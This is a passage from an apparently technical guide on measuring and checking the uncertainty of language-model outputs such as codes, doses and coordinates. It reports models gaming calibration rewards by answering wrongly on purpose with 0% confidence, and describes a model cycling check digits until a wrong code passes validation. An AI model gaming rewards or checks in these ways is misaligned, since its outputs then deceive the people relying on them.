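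Epstein and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the flat coverage, called the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has a full distribution of plausible answers but treats a random slice of it as the whole each time it responds. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range covers 99% of the slice, or about 64% of the full distribution, and a 90% range covers about 59%. Asking for a higher confidence level therefore adds very little coverage.

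If the hypothesis is right, asking the model for a range many times would help. To get a 90% range, a program would collect the answers and take the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the range implied by the model's full distribution. Repeated asking would not help if that distribution were centred on the wrong value.

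The correction they tested, conformal prediction, widens every range by an amount learned from questions with known answers. It doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Coverage came close to the requested levels for all the models, and the average Winkler score fell by 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges.

Larger and newer models also give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical forecasts, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit, and let them search news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the true value, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%. When the prompt didn't mention a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%, so prompts should name one. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when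 it was over 100,000. The models gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, so the widths contain information a correction can use.

### Reading token probabilities

Some providers return the probability of each token a model writes, but these probabilities are easy to misread when a number spans several tokens.

In the earlier latitude example, the model had about an eight in a million chance of writing exactly 48.353816, but its bell curve gives a 95% chance that the town lies within 0.1 degrees, or 11 km, of that value. The 95% is the total probability of the roughly 200,000 strings in that range. A program normally can't calculate that total because, as *Certain but not Probable* (2025) points out, providers supply probabilities only for the sequence the model wrote.

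Multiplying the probabilities of the leading digits is a partial solution. For 4, 8 and 3, the product is about 68%, which is the model's probability that the latitude is between 48.3 and 48.4. But this fails where digits roll over. The latitudes 47.9999 and 48.0001 are 22 m apart but differ from the second digit on. A model that puts nearly all its probability between these two latitudes could still split it between 7 and 8 at the second digit.

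A dose that begins with 8 could be 8, 82 or 820. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* counts a single digit as the whole answer only if the next token ends the answer. It also sets aside cases where the five most probable tokens hold less than 90% of the total probability. Without such rules, a program could report the model's confidence in the first digit as confidence in the whole dose.

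Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens creates another bias. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured several kinds of token-level certainty in five open-weight models on mathematics and science questions. Tokens containing digits had higher certainty than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a split word had higher certainty than the first. An answer can therefore get a high average just because it contains many numbers. Certainty was also better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question, and for GPT-OSS-20B it was almost useless at separating right answers from wrong ones.

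Reasoning makes token probabilities even less informative. If a model has already written "so the dose is 82 mg" in its reasoning, the tokens of the final answer repeat it and have a probability near 100%. Michael and colleagues found this problem in their own planned analysis. Software that enforces a schema can also inflate token probabilities. In the earlier example, removing "unknown" made a 4 look much more likely.

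Post-training also worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The chat versions' calibration error was about 16 percentage points higher on average, even though they answered more questions correctly.

Token probabilities work best when the whole answer is a single token. FermiEval's answers are small whole numbers, so Epstein and colleagues could read GPT-4o-mini's probability for each one directly. Ranges built from these probabilities contained the correct answer 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level, which was much better than the ranges the model stated. The same method would suit a model that chooses a code by writing an option letter such as "B", but not one that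 writes out the code itself, such as 128053003.

### Comparing repeated answers

Sampling many answers to the same question avoids the problem with digits, because a program can treat 48.3538 and 48.3541 as nearly the same. For a measurement, the middle 90% of the answers gives a range, and for an identifier, the share of answers that agree gives a rough probability.

Estimating uncertainty from the spread of repeated answers takes many calls to the model. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found a method that needs less computation for models whose internal states are accessible. They trained small networks to predict the spread of 100 sampled answers from those states, before the model had written a digit. The predictions matched the real spread closely on number series like those in training and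 somewhat less well on new kinds of data.

However it is obtained, the spread of a model's answers measures how much they differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers for the column in Innsbruck were close together but in the wrong place.

Agreement between repeated samples is evidence that an answer is correct only if wrong answers would vary, and often they don't. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors in which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its most probable reply. These errors didn't become rarer as models got larger, although other errors did. The researchers scored a detector based on disagreement by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing scores 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detector scored 46% on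 the repeated errors and 88% on other errors.

Reasoning makes models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. On 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so it is still worth using, but three matching answers from a reasoning model are weaker evidence than they look. Althoubi also found that, in the smaller model, the probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness with reasoning off but error with it on.

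Sampling a second model is a better way to find disagreement than taking more samples from the first. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. Two models can still make the same mistake if it is common in their training text.

### Setting a radius from known errors

Conformal prediction bases the uncertainty estimate on the model's recorded errors rather than on the model's own estimate of its accuracy. The method works the same way for values from a language model, a geocoder or a person.

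Suppose the home-nursing service has 99 addresses whose positions it knows from earlier visits. A program geocodes them and measures each error. If the 90th smallest error is 35 m, the pipeline attaches a radius of 35 m to every new address, and the circle should contain the house 90% of the time.

Adding the new address's unknown error to the sorted list would give 100 entries. If the new address is the same kind of case as the others, its error is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors. For n known cases, the position to use is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

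For 99% coverage with the same 99 addresses, the service uses the error at position 99, which is the largest on the list. If that error is more than 50 m, the service can't claim on this evidence that it locates 99% of addresses to within 50 m. For 99.9% coverage, it would need at least 999 known addresses.

The 90% is also an average over many possible lists. With a single list of 99, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. A longer list narrows this range.

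When the model gives a range instead of a single value, Epstein and colleagues measure how far each true value lies outside the range, using a negative distance for values inside it. They take the distance at the same position in the sorted list and move both limits outwards by that amount. If that distance is 3 kg, a model's estimate of 70–80 kg for a patient's weight becomes 67–83 kg.

#### When the guarantee fails

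The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the known cases and the new one is equally probable. A random sample of the pipeline's own addresses satisfies this, but a set of addresses that were easy to survey may not, because they may also be easy to geocode.

The assumption fails completely in a new region. If the service learned its 35 m radius in one English county and then expanded to Bayamón in Puerto Rico, the old list would not measure errors there. For the street addresses that Google's geocoder found in Padilla's Bayamón test, a 90% radius would be about 2 km. The pipeline would still attach 35 m to every point, and nothing in the output would show the change. A new model version, a new type of form or a changed prompt can also make an old list invalid, so the designer needs to repeat the measurement after each of these changes.

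#### Why one radius is wasteful

Suppose that 80 of the 99 addresses are in towns, with errors under 30 m, and 19 are on farms, with errors from 100 m to 3 km. The 90th smallest error is then the tenth smallest farm error, perhaps 700 m. Every town address gets a radius of 700 m, though 30 m would do, and the pipeline would reject all of them under a 50 m tolerance. Overall coverage is still the intended 90%, but the circle misses almost half of the farms.

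One solution is to keep separate lists for towns and farms, if there are enough known addresses of each kind. Another is to start with a rough radius for each address, such as 20 m for a "ROOFTOP" match and 500 m for an "APPROXIMATE" one. Each error is divided by the radius for that address, and the radii are then multiplied by the 90th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 1.5, the radii become 30 m and 750 m. The rough radius only has to be larger where errors are larger, so it can come from a model's stated range or the spread of its answers.

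### Correcting the confidence of identifiers

For a code, the program can compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on known cases. If a model gives 95% confidence to each of 120 diagnosis codes in old notes and 84 are right, the program should treat "95%" as about 70%, give or take 8 points. Temperature scaling does something similar for token probabilities. It raises each candidate's probability to the same power, chosen to fit known cases, and rescales the results to total 100%.

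Correcting a model's confidence scores makes their average match its accuracy but adds no information about which codes are right. In Born and colleagues' test with given passages, GPT-5.2 got 30% of its SNOMED CT codes right. Assigning 30% confidence to every code would be perfectly calibrated for that test but wouldn't help identify the correct ones. Checking the codes against a registry adds a little information and raises the figure to 35%. On DoseBench, GPT-5.6-terra was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so correcting its confidence scores would do little to tell them apart.

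The conformal equivalent of a radius is a list of codes. If a search ranks the candidates for each diagnosis, a program can record the rank of the correct code in each of 99 notes whose codes are known. If the 90th smallest rank is 3, the top three candidates will include the right code about 90% of the time. But a medical record needs a single code. The studies of stated confidence described here used exam questions, trivia and estimates, so a designer has to measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on codes.

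### Training models to be calibrated

Ordinary training for reasoning scores answers as most benchmarks do, so it too rewards guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30%, but -0.27 if it states 90%. On the kind of question used in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.03, against 0.37 with ordinary training, and was almost as accurate. On six unfamiliar tests, its calibration error averaged 0.21, against 0.46 with ordinary training. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for a pipeline to use the model's stated confidence without correction.

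If the reward did not include a point for a right answer, the best strategy would be to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, which would earn the maximum score of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage this and showed that models learn to do it on some questions in real datasets. A logarithmic penalty can encourage it even with the extra point. A model with a 50% chance of being right would then score −0.19 on average by answering honestly, but zero by being wrong on purpose and stating 0% confidence.

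They also relate these rewards to training models to decline questions. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), the expected score from answering is above 0 only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, the largest in Kalai and colleagues' test.

Right-or-wrong rewards suit identifiers. For measurements, *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) rewards a set of sampled answers together. The set scores well if its answers are close to the true value and also differ from one another by a suitable amount. Suppose the true value is 5 and the samples are 3, 4 and 8. Scoring each answer separately by its squared error would favour 3 over 8 and push all the samples towards the same value. The joint reward gives 8 more credit than 3 because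 8 is the only sample above the true value. On predictions of program speed, memory use and molecular properties, this training improved both calibration and accuracy.

Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, trained models to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal, a figure people with diabetes use to decide their insulin dose. They trained a second network to predict the size of each error and used its prediction as the confidence score. The score ranked estimates by reliability better than stated confidence or token probabilities did, including for meals described in other languages. Because the score only ranks estimates, a designer would still need meals with known carbohydrate content to convert it into a range in grams.

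In the same study, the researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model only to imitate worked examples. Its carbohydrate estimates were more accurate than those of the models with confidence scores. But when they sent it 500 general requests unrelated to food, it replied to 73% of them with a carbohydrate estimate.

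## Checking a value before the next system receives it

A calibrated confidence score gives the error rate for a group of values, but a pipeline has to accept or stop each value individually. Checks compare a value with fixed rules, a registry, the rest of the record and the source text. Running the cheapest ones first leaves fewer values for the slower ones:

| Check | What it catches | What it lets through |
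|---|---|---|
| Type and format | A latitude of 512, a patient number with six digits instead of seven | Anything well formed |
| Check digit | Any single wrong digit, most swapped digits | One random number in ten, and every real code |
| Existence in the registry | Invented codes, and retired ones if the program looks for them | Real codes for the wrong thing |
| Plausible range | Tenfold doses, points in the sea | Errors that stay inside the range |
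| Agreement with other fields | A patient number that belongs to someone else | Errors that affect both fields in the same way |
| Return trip | A code whose official name doesn't fit the note | Two places with the same name |

The first two checks take a few lines of code. An existence check needs a copy of the registry or a connection to one. Range checks run instantly, but an expert has to set the limits and keep them up to date. A return trip usually needs a call to another service.

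### How a check digit works

Most payment cards use a check digit calculated with the Luhn algorithm. Suppose the hospital added such a digit to Ada Finch's patient number, 0417093. A program would first double every other digit, starting with the rightmost, and subtract 9 from any result above 9.

| Digit | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
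| Result | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

The results add up to 28. The check digit is 2, the amount needed to reach the next multiple of 10, so the full number is 04170932. A program that receives the number repeats the sum, adds the check digit and tests whether the total is a multiple of 10. If a model miscopies the 3 as an 8, doubling it gives 16, which becomes 7. The total is then 31, so the program rejects the number.

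The Luhn algorithm catches every single-digit error and every swap of neighbouring digits except between 09 and 90. If 04170932 is written as 04179032, for example, the total is still 30. Losing the leading zero doesn't change the total either, so only a length check would catch 4170932.

SNOMED CT uses the Verhoeff scheme, which catches all swaps of neighbouring digits. Luhn adds the digits, and order doesn't affect a sum, so it relies on doubling every second digit to detect swaps. Verhoeff replaces addition with a lookup table in which order matters. For example, combining 1 with 5 gives 6, but combining 5 with 1 gives 9. Before combining the digits, Verhoeff uses a second table to replace each one according to its position. A 3 stays 3 in the last place but becomes 6 in the place before it.

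The program starts at zero, works through the digits from right to left and accepts the code if the final value is zero. For 128053003, the code for deep vein thrombosis, the running values are 3, 4, 9, 3, 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0, so the code passes.

SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* compares the Luhn and Verhoeff schemes on the kinds of mistakes people make when typing numbers. Luhn misses 4–5% of them and Verhoeff 2–3%, mostly cases where someone adds or omits a digit.

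Those rates don't apply to invented codes. For any set of other digits, one of the ten possible final digits passes. If a model makes up 1,000 codes with random final digits, about 100 will pass, so the pipeline still has to look up each code. The invented SNOMED CT codes in Born and colleagues' tests failed far more often than codes with random final digits would, but a model that can run programs could easily calculate a correct check digit for a code that doesn't exist. American diagnosis codes such as E11.9 have no check digit.

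### Looking a code up in the right release

Whether a SNOMED CT code passes a check depends on which edition and release the server uses. HL7 explains that no single distribution contains every code. The International Edition holds the shared concepts, and national editions add their own. If a program doesn't name an edition, the server may use the latest International Edition or its default for the region. If the program names an edition without a date, the server may use that edition's latest release. The same code could therefore get different results on different servers, or on the same server after a new release.

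The designer should fix both the edition and the release date to match the receiving hospital's system. Born and colleagues, for example, used the US Edition of 1 March 2025 throughout. Both are needed because different editions can have the same release date, and HL7 recommends that servers refuse requests that specify only a date. HL7 also requires a server to report the edition and version it used for each lookup, and the pipeline should store both with the code.

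A program can detect many foreign codes before it consults the registry. In a SNOMED CT concept code, the two digits before the check digit are 00 for an international concept and 10 for one from an extension. In an extension code, the seven digits before the 10 identify the organisation that issued it, so the program can compare them with a list of approved extensions. Born and colleagues found about a dozen extension numbers that belonged to no organisation. In the set-up where GPT-5.2 quotes each passage, 27% of its invented codes also had an invalid pair of digits before the check digit.

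Retired codes need a separate test because they remain in the registry. HL7 defines an "inactive" property for them but doesn't require servers to include it in every reply, so the program should request it. A model can still choose a retired code when it is given a list of real codes. About 0.6% of the distinct codes that Born and colleagues' models chose from search results were retired, presumably because the search index included retired codes.

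Replacing a retired code automatically can introduce a new error. SNOMED International's *Concept Inactivation* says that an outdated concept may have one replacement, several possible ones or none. Even a single replacement may be more general than the original. SNOMED International's *Get History Data* describes how to look up why a code was retired and which active codes have similar meanings. A cautious program would replace a code only if the registry marks another as the "same as" it, and would send all other retired codes to a person.

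### Coordinates in the wrong place

Limits of 90 degrees for latitude and 180 for longitude miss most mistakes in coordinates. Suppose the geocoder places Ada Finch's house at 53.2, −0.2, in the English county of Lincolnshire. The nursing service works only in that county, so the designer adds a tighter limit, with latitudes from 52.6 to 53.7 and longitudes from −1.0 to 0.4. Three common mistakes would have these results:

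| Stored position | Mistake | Location | Global limits | County limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, 53.2 | Latitude and longitude swapped | Indian Ocean | Pass | Fail |
| 0, 0 | Zeros in place of missing values | Atlantic, off West Africa | Pass | Fail |
| 53.2, 0.2 | Minus sign lost | Lincolnshire, 27 km east of the right point | Pass | Pass |

Checking that latitude is within 90 degrees of zero and longitude within 180 catches a swap of the two only if the longitude is beyond 90 degrees, as it is in Kansas. A program should treat 0, 0 as a missing position but accept a longitude of 0 with any other latitude, because the Greenwich meridian runs through inhabited places such as Lincolnshire.

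Comparing fields can catch the lost minus sign. If the address is in Ashby, the point should be within a few kilometres of the village's centre. Similarly, the name and date of birth in the note should match those registered under the patient number. This comparison fails if the model reads another patient's details from the same page, because that patient's name, date of birth and number match each other.

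### Limits for doses

A program must convert a dose to a standard unit before comparing it with a limit. It can convert 0.082 g to 82 mg, but it can't convert 0.82 mL to milligrams without knowing the strength of the medicine.

Suppose a pharmacist sets these limits for enoxaparin in the home-visit pipeline. They are illustrations, not medical advice:

- 0.9–1.1 mg/kg per injection
- 150 mg per injection, whatever the patient's weight
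- 2.2 mg/kg per day

Ada Finch's dose of 82 mg twice a day passes all three checks. If the interval changed from 12 hours to 6, each injection would still pass, but the daily total of 328 mg would exceed her limit of about 180 mg.

A weight-based limit can't catch a dose calculated from the wrong weight. If someone enters her weight of 181 pounds as 181 kilograms, the dose becomes 181 mg. That is still 1 mg/kg of the recorded weight, so only the fixed limit of 150 mg stops it. For a patient who weighs 50 kg, the same mistake gives a dose of 110 mg, which passes every limit. Only a comparison with an earlier weight would catch it.

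### Hard and soft limits in hospitals

Many hospitals use infusion pumps with built-in dose limits. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but a hard limit blocks the dose. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn unit. Hard limits blocked 160 attempts, some at 7–29 times the maximum dose. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt in Bogotá to give noradrenaline at 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute, when the limit was 0.8.

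Some of the 160 blocked doses may not have been mistakes. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of them and found that 5 might have come from nurses temporarily raising the rate to fill the tubing faster.

Staff mostly override soft limits. The largest study, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), analysed 13.7 million infusions from 2014–2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. On average, staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about large changes in rate. Hard limits produced about 7% of all alerts but 68% of the cases that the study counted as reprogramming. This comparison overstates how well hard limits work, because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a success, even though staff could also respond by turning off the dose-checking software.

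Soft limits still prevented some errors. In the newborn unit, staff overrode 79% of the alerts for doses above the soft maximum but changed or cancelled the other 2,093 infusions. Hard limits blocked only 160 infusions, although those doses were generally more extreme.

Clinicians often ignore warnings from prescribing software, too. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. Inpatient prescriptions generated more than three alerts per drug. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* examined 11,350 overridden high-priority alerts in Jeddah, 41% of which concerned doses. Prescribers and pharmacists were significantly less likely to respond appropriately to the dose alerts than to the others.

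Many overrides are reasonable, because doctors often deliberately exceed the usual dose. But frequent false alarms lead people to dismiss important alerts too (alert fatigue). Making every limit hard could delay treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a case in which this happened because an alert was almost impossible to override.

In a pipeline, a soft limit has an effect only if exceeding it sends the record to a person, who may also suffer from alert fatigue. Hard limits suit doses that no patient should receive. Soft limits should be wide enough to produce few false alarms. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how to test limits before use by turning a hospital's past error reports into test cases. The designer should also run the limits on past correct orders to count the false alarms.

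Even well-chosen limits can't catch an error if users bypass them. In Bogotá, 34% of infusions bypassed the pumps' drug limits. A pipeline's only route to the pharmacy should therefore go through the checks. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues also point out that limits can't detect the wrong drug or patient, or a safe dose that differs from the doctor's order.

### Return trips

A return-trip check converts a value back into words or a place and compares the result with the source. Unlike an existence check, it can catch a code that exists but refers to the wrong thing, such as a code whose official name is "Pneumonia" when the note says "deep vein thrombosis".

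Differences in wording make the comparison harder. SNOMED CT's name for Ada Finch's condition is "Deep venous thrombosis", which differs from the note by one word. The program should first compare the note with all registered synonyms and use a language model only for the remaining cases. A model given both names has an easier task than one that must recall a code, but it still makes mistakes. In a similar task run by Born and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected the label "facial nerve" for "VII" on the grounds that VII is a cranial nerve. The facial nerve is the seventh cranial nerve.

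For coordinates, the program sends the point to a reverse geocoder, which returns the address or place there. If the minus sign is missing from the longitude, the result will be a village 27 km from Ashby. The reverse geocoder should come from a different company than the original geocoder, because an error in a single database can affect both lookups. A house just outside a village may be listed under a neighbouring village, so a mismatch is a reason for review but doesn't prove an error.

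Converting a coordinate back to a place name and comparing it with the source text can confirm the location only as precisely as the source text gives it. For example, MaxMind's default point in Kansas would pass this check if the source text gave only "United States".

### Using a second model as a checker

A second model is useful as a check only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time; random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, from Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

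Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges that chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, that rises to about 4.8%, so the second judge would miss about 60% of the first one's errors.

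Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the weaker models were right only 66% of the time, so one of them would contradict about a third of the leading model's correct answers. Sending every disagreement to a person would create a lot of unnecessary work.

Checking with a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a model designed to make judgements. The language models repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning.

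None of these studies tested doses or codes. Two models are less likely to write the same wrong nine-digit code by chance than to choose the same wrong option out of three, but models with similar tendencies can still produce the same error, as with the procedure code 84120 in Soroush and colleagues' test. It is better to give the checker information the first model didn't have, such as the code's official name, and to treat its agreement as weak evidence.

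### What to do when a check fails

The pipeline can reject the value, give the model one more attempt or send the record to a person. The best choice depends on the failure:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrong type or format | One retry with a specific error message |
| Wrong check digit or unknown code | Search the registry for the words in the note |
| Retired code | Send to a person, unless the registry lists an exact equivalent |
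| Dose above a hard limit | Reject the order and phone the hospital |
| Failed return trip | Send to a person |
| No reply from the registry | Repeat the lookup without asking the model for another code |

Unlimited retries are dangerous because they can turn an invented code into a valid but wrong one. For example, the SNOMED CT code for a serum potassium measurement is 271236005. Suppose a model gets one digit wrong and writes 271238005, and the pipeline returns the error "invalid check digit". The model keeps the first eight digits and tries other endings until it reaches 271238006, which passes the check but is the code for a serum chloride measurement. One of the ten possible final digits always passes, so the model needs at most ten attempts to find it.

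The results from Born and colleagues suggest how much damage retrying until a code exists could do. With given passages, 143 of every 1,000 codes from GPT-5.2 did not exist, and about 35% of the rest were right. If the model retried until it had replaced all 143 with codes that exist, and 35% of the replacements were also right, about 50 would be right and 93 would be valid but wrong. The real result might be worse, because the model had already failed to recall these codes. Rejecting all 143 would instead leave gaps in known places.

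The error message "Invalid check digit" may lead the model to change the last digit. A better message is "This code is not in the registry. Copy the words in the note that name the test, or return null." The program can then search for those words. It should also record the failed first attempt, because a value that needed a retry deserves more suspicion than one that passed the first time.

Resending an order can also duplicate it, if the pharmacy's system received the first one but its reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a program that checks whether an action has already succeeded before allowing a single retry. In simulations, it significantly reduced duplicate actions. The check has to examine the record's content, because a record can exist with some of its fields missing.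 Each order also has a unique key, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeat.

### The home-visit order, check by check

Suppose the first draft of Ada Finch's order contains four errors. The checks find all of them:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Type and format | Rejects patient number 417093, which has lost its leading zero |
| Check digit | Rejects diagnosis code 128053004 |
| Existence | Finds the corrected code, 128053003, active in the required edition |
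| Plausible range | Rejects a dose of 820 mg |
| Agreement with other fields | Matches her name and date of birth to patient 0417093, and her weight to the last one on file |
| Return trip | Matches the code's name to the diagnosis, but finds that the point 53.2, 0.2 is in the wrong village |

After the pipeline corrects the dose to 82 mg and restores the minus sign in the longitude, the order passes every check, but the nurse still goes to the wrong house.

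The county has two villages called Ashby, each with a Mill Lane, and the geocoder returned a point in the wrong one. The point 53.2, −0.2 is inside the county and close to the centre of an Ashby. The reverse geocoder returns "12 Mill Lane, Ashby", which matches the note. A second geocoder might make the same error. The note has no postcode, so it doesn't show which village is meant. The pipeline could get the postcode from the patient registry, or request every match from the geocoder and send the record to a person if there is more than one.

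## Deciding which values pass without human review

A value can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, as in the order for the wrong Ashby. A program therefore scores how likely each passing value is to be right, accepts those above a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, the error rate among accepted values, but it also sends more values to people. The designer sets a limit on selective risk and looks for the threshold that accepts the most values within that limit.

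How likely an error must be before a value needs human review depends on what errors and reviews cost. If a review costs $2 and a wrong address costs $100 in wasted travel, a review pays for itself when the chance of an error is above 2%, assuming the reviewer always finds the error. The limit for doses needs to be much lower because a wrong dose can injure a patient.

The more fields a record has, the more likely it is to need review, just as it is more likely to contain an error. If each of the four fields in the home-visit order passes without review 90% of the time, and the fields are independent, only 66% of orders will skip review entirely.

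### Comparing scores

A score is useful only if correct values tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only the ranking, so a score can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated.

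Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, compared scores for fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices, about 27% of them wrongly. Three of the scores were simple ones. The others came from classifiers, programs that learned from 1,072 fields with known answers to predict whether a value is right:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 |
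| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier: agreement between two different readings | 0.828 |
| Classifier: token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier: text-recognition signals | 0.896 |
| Classifier: everything except the second reading | 0.911 |
| Classifier: everything | 0.928 |

A cut-off of 0.5 accepted every field when applied to stated confidence or average token probability, and nearly every field when applied to agreement among samples. An average can hide one doubtful digit in a long number, and token probabilities worked much better when a classifier also used their minimum, spread and similar statistics.

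The text-recognition signals come from the software that converts a scanned page into text and scores how legible each word was. If the software misreads a smudged 3 as an 8, the language model may copy the 8 with a probability near 100%, because nothing in the text suggests a problem. These signals help with scans but don't exist for typed notes.

The two readings use the same model but different requests. The first names a field and requires a value, so the model tends to invent values for fields that the invoice doesn't contain. The second asks the model to list whatever it finds, so it invents less but overlooks inconspicuous fields. If the first reading gives a tax number and the second lists none, the number is suspect. Repeating the first request five times is less informative, because every repetition requires a value and so encourages the same kind of invention.

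Part of the improvement from the second reading, from 0.911 to 0.928, could be chance, because the test had only 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong. Kumar, who works at the software company Perfios, tested only one model.

The paper also reports 99.1% accuracy when the pipeline accepts the best 80% of fields, which is impossible in this test. Only about 73% of the values were right, so even with a perfect ranking, the accepted 80% would include some wrong ones, and accuracy could not exceed 92%. The paper's abstract suggests that the 99.1% may apply only to the fields with the highest scores.

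On receipts, which the classifier had not been trained on, its AUC was still 0.858, but its calibration error was 0.237. Recalibrating it on receipts with known answers cut the error to 0.025. A score can therefore rank fields fairly well on a new type of document even when its percentages are far off, so the designer needs examples of each type with known answers to set the threshold.

### Models that expose no probabilities

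Anthropic's models don't return token probabilities, and neither do some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes CONSTRUCT, a method that works without them. It sends the document, the schema and the finished record to a checking model in five parallel requests. Some requests ask for a score for each field, and some ask for a single score for the record. Others ask the model to list the doubtful fields before it scores the record, and CONSTRUCT gives each listed field a score of 0.1 and every other field 0.9. A field's final score is the average of its scores.

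CONSTRUCT also combines the field scores into a record score using a harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply. If 19 fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is about 0.9, but the harmonic mean is 0.5. One doubtful field can therefore cause the whole record to be marked for review.

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on records from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It had a higher AUC than simpler checks on all four datasets, even though it used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for checking. Among the simpler checks, asking about each field in a separate request worked better than asking about all fields together, but a schema with 50 fields would need 50 requests.

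Both authors work at Cleanlab, which sells scores of this kind, and they prepared the datasets themselves. They describe companies where people handle only 1–5% of cases and software handles the rest reliably. In their own tests, however, every model made at least one error in at least 23% of the documents in every dataset, so reviewing 5% would have left most of the faulty documents unreviewed.

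### The threshold rule

To set a threshold, the designer needs scored fields with known answers. A program tries different thresholds and chooses the lowest one that satisfies this rule:

(1 + errors) / (1 + accepted) ≤ limit

Here is an invented example with 800 known fields:

| Lowest score accepted | Fields accepted | Errors | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99 | 0 | 1/100 = 1% |
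| 0.95 | 199 | 3 | 4/200 = 2% |
| 0.90 | 399 | 11 | 12/400 = 3% |
| 0.80 | 599 | 29 | 30/600 = 5% |

With a limit of 2%, the program chooses a threshold of 0.95, which accepts about 25% of fields. The 3 errors in the 199 accepted fields just meet the limit. One more error would raise the result to 2.5%, and the program would have to choose a higher threshold.

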